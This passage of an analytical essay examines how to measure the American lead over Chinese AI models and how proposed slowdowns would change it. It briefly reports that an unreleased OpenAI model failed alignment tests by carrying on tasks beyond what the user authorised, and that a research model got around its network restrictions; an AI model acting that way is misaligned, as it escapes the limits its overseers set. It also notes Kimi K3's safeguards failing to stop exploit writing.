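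| Fable 5's return, 1 July | 8.2 months | 8.5 months |

The results differ by up to 4.5 months, which is not much less than the 5.7-month width of scaling01's 90 per cent interval for the same forecast. Better benchmark data would not reduce this difference.

### The wait for the weights

The choice of date matters less for the follower's model. When UK AISI and CAISI published their test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, Moonshot had not yet released the weights but planned to do so by 27 July. It met that date, as Lv (2026) reported the next day in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Measuring to the release of the weights instead of the announcement lengthens Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Kimi K3 from 7.9 months to 8.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro's from 7.1 to 7.5.

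The wait was similar for GLM-5.3 (about two weeks) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (12 days). It could easily become longer, since a developer can announce a model and then decide not to release the weights.

Misuse also doesn't always require the weights. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits in the government test, so its users may not have needed the weights for that. From 27 July, Moonshot could no longer monitor or ban users who ran their own copy. Most people still couldn't do that, because the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

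### Is the real lead two months longer?

ChinaTalk argues that public release dates understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven months.

Let h_F be the time a frontier developer uses a model internally before releasing it, and h_L the same for the follower. Moving both dates back to first internal use gives

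$$\text{internal lead} = \text{public lead} + h_F - h_L$$

Holding models back before release distorts the measured lead only if American and Chinese companies hold them for different lengths of time. If both hold their models for three months, the public release dates give the right lead. Adding two months to that lead assumes that American companies hold their models two months longer than Chinese companies do.

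The 12.4 months in the table run from an internal date at Anthropic to a public date in China, so by the formula they overstate the internal lead if the Chinese developer also uses its model before releasing it. A lag measured from 24 February already includes the time the American developer held its model before release, so adding ChinaTalk's two months would count that time twice.

Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get* that OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before its release, and that it kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when the "Q*" project already existed. By public dates, DeepSeek's R1 ended o1-preview's lead after 4.3 months. Counted from November 2023, the lead would be about 14 months. But an early research result is not a finished model, and a fair comparison would also have to date R1 from DeepSeek's first promising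 experiment.

More recent evidence is weaker. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been in internal use before release, but gives no durations. In mid-July scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had finished training, and both came out about seven weeks later. If Fable 5.1 had finished training by then, its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index was at least 110 days instead of 64.

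Buck thinks long delays before release are mostly over. Competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training and testing, and even for Mythos Preview, outsiders saw the test results within weeks of its first internal use. Buck estimates that working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This estimate covers everything insiders know that is useful for AI safety, with the most weight on how companies train and safeguard their models, so its similarity to ChinaTalk's two months doesn't support that figure.

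There is even less evidence for Chinese models. On a ChinaTalk podcast, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie recalled that in 2023 Chinese companies held models back for three to six months while regulators worked out an approval process. That delay would have offset much of the time GPT-4 was held before release. Epoch AI's seven-month average starts in 2023, so a flat correction of two months is probably too large for its early part. According to Sheehan, the rules since 2023 have required a lot of testing, mainly for political content, but have not firmly blocked releases.

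A delayed model can also be mistaken for one that is finished but withheld. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule and might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. One source blamed the new US restrictions on computing power. If a chip shortage is keeping Zhipu from finishing the model, the internal lead grows along with the public one. If Zhipu had already finished it and was only waiting to publish, the internal lead would be shorter than the release dates suggest.

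For Mythos Preview, h_F was 1.4 months up to the restricted release, or 3.4 months if Fable 5 counts as the public version. Two months is near the middle of that range if Chinese developers release their models at once. But Anthropic held this model back because it was unusually good at hacking, so it may not be typical. Two months seems a fair guess for 2026, though anything from zero to about three and a half months would also fit what is known.

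### Models that stay inside

OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready for its developer conference in the autumn and cancelled the launch the day before. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that the model had failed alignment tests, in which it carried on with tasks beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI kept it as a research project. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, but at first only to selected cybersecurity workers. Most of the evidence for its abilities comes from Google.

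Argon's lead began with its announcement if restricted release counts, but not if only public release does. GPT-6.1 Astra has no restricted or public release date, so a Chinese model could match it without ending any recorded lead.

Shelved models also distort the measured lag. Suppose an American company finishes a model with a score of 170 in October and shelves it, and the first public model with that score appears in January. If a Chinese model reaches 170 in July, the lag measured from public releases is six months, but the American company had reached that score nine months earlier.

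A change in release habits can therefore look like Chinese progress. If American companies began holding models back two months longer and Chinese releases continued as before, the measured lag would fall by up to two months. scaling01 suspected that this kind of delay explained much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up. That is a good reason not to conclude too much from one short lag, though a delay can't explain why K3 did much better on some tests than on others.

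The size of the internal models' lead is hard to establish. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. It cites more than two dozen unnamed sources on the companies' internal debates, but gives no benchmark scores or completion dates for the models, so the lead can't be calculated in benchmark points or months.

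Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart of these measurements as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next, unreleased model.

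That gap is good evidence that OpenAI's best internal model was ahead of its best public one in November, but perplexity is a poor measure of the size of the lead. Zvi notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the best ECI score rose by almost 30 points. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so a Chinese developer's figure would not be directly comparable.

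Progress on unreleased models can also stall. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got around its network restrictions. An 11-day pause is too short to show up in any estimate of the lead.

### Which dates to use

When the concern is misuse by the public, the end date is the day anyone can use the capability without effective safeguards. This is usually the day the weights are released, though a poorly protected online service may make it earlier. A frontier model's public release is a poor guide to this date, because Fable 5 came with filters against the uses that worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview. The start date for measuring preparation time is the day defenders get access.

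For commercial competition, public release is the right date for both the leading model and the one that catches up, since customers can't buy an internal model and many don't need the weights. Whether the product was on sale should also matter. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 in Arena's front-end coding ranking for 37 days, but it was offline for 19 of them.

Governments can get access to models before release. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. A comparison of state capability should therefore use internal dates on both sides, or the dates on which each government got access. The Chinese date may never become public. ChinaTalk considers whether Beijing might lock down a model as capable as Mythos Preview, in which case outsiders might not know that China had already caught up with it.

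Theft of an unreleased model would also end a lead with little public notice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders find it especially hard to assess what unreleased models can do and how much damage a thief could do with them.

For AI-assisted research inside a company, the lead starts when staff first use the model in their work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because a company's best internal models help build the products it releases later. By this standard, Mythos Preview's lead began on 24 February, even if the early version was weaker than the one Anthropic tested for publication.

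Internal and public dates may differ most for models capable of AI research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant expected companies to sell smaller models distilled from an unreleased one, partly because releasing the large model would let competitors distil it. Dates based on public benchmark results would then be those of the smaller models, although the company's researchers would have been using the larger one for some time.

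## What happens to the lead if the leading developers slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this *pacing*. Companies would keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would check that they had. Democracies could do this without China, but in a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says they can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down "by more than this amount", Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

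The follower in this claim is China, whether or not its models are open-weight. The relevant measure is the forward lead, because the claim depends on when a Chinese developer would overtake American developers that had slowed down. Internal dates matter more than release dates, because Amodei worries about who builds the most capable AI rather than who sells it.

Two months later, he estimated the size of the lead in a second essay, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases as saying that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. "Ahead" is as vague here as it was when David Sacks used it, but the range includes both the base rate of seven to eight months and scaling01's forecast of 11 months for Claude Mythos Preview.

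In the first essay, Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of six to 12 months covers the lower end of that at best, so he also wants the lead to grow. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

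### If the follower keeps its pace

In the invented example from the first section, the score gap is eight points, the frontier gains 16 points a year and the follower gains 12. If every frontier developer stopped today, the follower would catch up in 8/12 of a year, or eight months. A government that limited the pause to the six-month lag would end it two months too early, with the follower still two points behind.

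If the frontier slows to a pace of a′ instead of stopping, the follower closes the gap at g − a′ points a year:

$$\text{time until the follower draws level} = \frac{D}{g - a'}$$

At six points a year, that is 8/(12 − 6) of a year, or 16 months.

| Frontier's new pace (points a year) | Follower draws level after | Frontier's delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 16 months | 10 months |
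| 9 | 32 months | 14 months |
| 12 | never | no limit |

The last column compares the frontier with its old schedule. In the second row, the frontier gains eight points in 16 months instead of six months, so it is ten months late.

That column is the amount of slowing Amodei writes about, and it shows that his claim is right if the follower's pace is fixed. The follower reaches every capability level on the same date as before, and slowing down only moves the frontier's date closer to the follower's. The frontier can therefore delay reaching a level by up to its forward lead at that level without falling behind. The relevant lead is the one at the level where the two would meet, which neither has reached yet. In the example, that lead is longer than today's because the frontier was pulling away. If the follower had been faster, it would be shorter, and a long, gentle slowdown would produce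 less delay than a full stop.

The ECI figures from July 2026 give a rough real-world example. Chinese models were about 7.1 points behind and improving by 9.8 points a year, while the frontier improved by 14. If frontier developers had stopped completely, Chinese models would have caught up in just under nine months. If they had slowed to half speed, catching up would have taken two and a half years, and if they had slowed by 30 per cent, the gap would have stayed the same. Linear projections are unreliable that far ahead, but the lead clearly shrinks much more slowly under a moderate slowdown than under a pause.

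The measured lag would be a poor warning signal during a pause. In the example, it would rise from six months to eight while the follower climbed through levels that the frontier had passed at its old speed, then drop to zero on the day the follower caught up. The score gap would be a better signal because it would fall by a point a month from the start.

All of this assumes that every leading developer slows down. If Anthropic slowed alone, OpenAI or Google would set the frontier and the American lead would hardly change, though Anthropic's own lead would shrink.

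### How much delay the current proposals would cause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes much smaller measures, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer may not use a significantly better new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities, by at least six weeks.

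Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these steps the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

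The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this effect a little. The estimates have wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer waiting period also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

If China's pace didn't change, each month of delay would shorten the lead at that level by one month. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would then reduce it by about two months by the time AI research was fully automated, and later by up to five months. Both reductions are smaller than the six-month lead at the bottom of Amodei's range. Whether the lead is six months or 12 therefore matters little for the rule he wants Congress to pass, but it matters a lot for a one-year pause.

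### If the follower slows down too

If the leading developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too. ChinaTalk credits the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of Forethought with working out how the United States might slow down, but says nobody had combined this with what is known about China's dependence on American models. It concludes that slowing down would endanger the lead less than many people think, so the US could regulate without first getting an agreement with China.

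The extreme case is the follower described in the first section, which copies the frontier after a constant delay. If the frontier paused, this follower would catch up after that delay and then stop improving, because it would have nothing left to copy.

A more realistic follower does some of its own research. Suppose that half of its 12 points a year come from that research and half from following the frontier, and that the second half shrinks in proportion to the frontier's pace. If the frontier slows from 16 points a year to six, the follower slows to 8.25. It then gains only 2.25 points a year and needs about three and a half years to close an eight-point gap, instead of the 16 months it would need if it kept its original pace. This overstates how long the lead would last, because a follower eight points behind still has plenty of existing models to learn from and wouldn't slow down at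 once. Such a follower would catch up in somewhere between 16 months and three and a half years.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what goes into new models, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to remove a sizable part of the lead, but probably not all of it. One reason is that capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so a large cut in compute reduces the lead by less than it might seem.

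The compute formula from "Estimating catch-up from its causes", with the same 16-fold advantage and 13-fold yearly growth, can put numbers on this. The result depends on whether distillation saves China a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the lead:

| Compute that US labs give up | Remaining advantage | Lead if distillation always saves 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always recovers half |
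|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 3.2 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | none | 3.2 months |

The last column is closer to ChinaTalk's reasoning and seems more plausible, since a follower can't learn much from a model that is barely better than its own. Even so, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a quarter. A lasting freeze would shorten it more each year. If American training compute stood still while China's grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, as the frontier's has, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in 22 months. Chip controls make such growth in China unlikely, but the effect of "limits on compute" depends heavily on whether they mean a one-time cut or a freeze.

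Limits on automated research mostly prevent the lead from growing, because they take away an advantage that American labs are only beginning to have.

### Holding finished models for longer

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, labs keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. If following the United States gives China six months of progress, and American labs hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would go without about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two sides may then not change much.

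A six-month delay in American releases would affect the public and internal leads differently if internal work continued at the same pace. If Chinese labs depended entirely on released American models, their own releases would also slip by six months, so the public lead would stay the same and the internal lead would grow by six months. If they didn't depend on those models at all, the internal lead would stay the same and the public lead would shrink by six months, to almost nothing. If half the delay passed through to Chinese releases, the public lead would shrink by three months and the internal lead would grow by three. The internal lead doesn't shrink in any of these cases, but in the last two China would appear to be catching up. A government that judged its policy by public benchmarks might therefore abandon it.

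Holding a model back also stops Chinese labs from learning from it in ways that other defences miss. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers. And even if a model's reasoning is hidden, its actions are visible when it edits files and runs tests on a developer's machine. A Chinese lab can train on those steps and use tests to check the code. Neither method works if nobody outside the company can use the model. Under limits on compute, by contrast, American models stay on the market and Chinese labs can go on learning from them.

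Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of the argument, with mixed results. It still led in general capability in December, but its lead in writing exploits lasted less than five months, even though Anthropic kept the model from the public and put filters on Fable 5. Distillation can't easily explain how Z.ai caught up so quickly. Either knowing that such a model was possible helped enough, or Z.ai did it independently.

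Holding models back also hurts developers commercially. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos back from February to June. He presumably meant the lead over other American companies. A rule that applied to all American companies would prevent that loss, and ChinaTalk doubts that the revenue American labs lost would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

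But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, holding models longer before release isn't pacing, because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. It would do nothing about the danger Amodei stresses most, which is AI speeding up AI research inside the companies.

### "Every month counts"

The opposing view is that China will carry on regardless. 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks as concluding from his estimate of the lead that "really, every month counts". If China's pace is fixed, each month of a complete stop does lose one of the eight points in the example. But a frontier that slowed to the follower's pace would lose none. Opposing that kind of slowdown as well requires believing that a wider gap is worth having for its own sake, for instance because whoever first automates AI research will pull far ahead of everyone else. President Trump seems to believe something like this. He rejected Amodei's proposal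 with the words "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

80,000 Hours objects that Sacks, as White House AI czar, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. The objection doesn't refute his argument, but it weakens it as a guide to policy, because if a month of lead is too valuable to give up for safety, it is also too valuable to give up for chip sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends such sales by arguing that they keep Chinese developers on American technology.

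A better argument for Sacks's side is that China might speed up. If it saw a chance to overtake, it could pool its compute, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race as a two-player game. In one of the game's four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints.

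For now, limits on Chinese developers' access to chips are helping to preserve the lead. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its computing power abroad. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president expects slower training and delayed model updates. The large conglomerates have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while startups such as Moonshot and Z.ai have to keep releasing models to raise money.

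ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. The six months in the title measure the lead in compute, but under the formula used above, losing that third would set China back about two months in capability. The setback would depend on enforcement, which the article describes as uncertain.

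People who favour slowing down also disagree about how much slowing the lead allows. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years of lead, and considers the cost of safety measures negligible by comparison. That is persuasive for testing and reporting rules, but less so for a deliberate slowdown. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* puts the American lead higher than Amodei does, particularly if the fear is that China would go on to push the frontier far beyond the point where it caught up. The evidence on followers supports separating catching up from pushing the frontier, because matching an existing model is easier than building a new one.

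Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks the US should resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the lead has to last only through the negotiations, rather than through all of the safety work, so a much shorter lead would be enough.

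### How large a lead would be enough?

People in Washington told Qian that the US needed to be further ahead before it could slow down. When she asked how far, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from the proposed policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and that by this standard the US would never be far enough ahead to slow down.

Qian attributes the worry to Chinese advantages other than model capability, and asks whether each could change the frontier during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite the attention given to those who return to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but power can't replace missing chips. Its supposed wealth of data doesn't help much either, since labs in both countries pretrain on largely the same internet,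 and only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese. Qian is convincing on all of these points for a slowdown of months, but over several years China's own chip production could change that conclusion.

A number does follow once someone says what the lead is for. If the frontier stops for T years and wants to have r points left at the end, it needs a score gap of

$$D = g\,T + r$$

If the follower gains 12 points a year, a leader that stops for one year must start 16 points ahead to finish four points ahead. That is twice the gap in the example. Benchmarks and past leads can help estimate g. How long the safety work will take is a technical judgment that nobody can make with much confidence. The value of r depends on what the lead is supposed to achieve.

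The last of these has had the least attention. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination. A lead of a few months may be useful immediately in cyberattacks, but in manufacturing or weapons it is worth little until someone has built the factories. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's strategy is to accept being behind on models and get ahead in using them.

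A decision-maker would also need to know whether the slowdown was real. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and that measuring it gets harder when companies keep their best models internal. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date of its next training run and the delay. Embedded evaluators could verify a slowdown at American companies, but not at Chinese ones. The New Indian Express notes that, from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

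China's view of the risk also matters. The Leuven model has four parameters: the size of the gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. According to The New Indian Express, the laggard in that model stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei's proposal relies mainly on restricting chips, and Stan reports that Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script. Tighter controls may therefore lengthen the lead while making China less likely to agree to slow down, and an estimate of the lead in months captures only the first effect.
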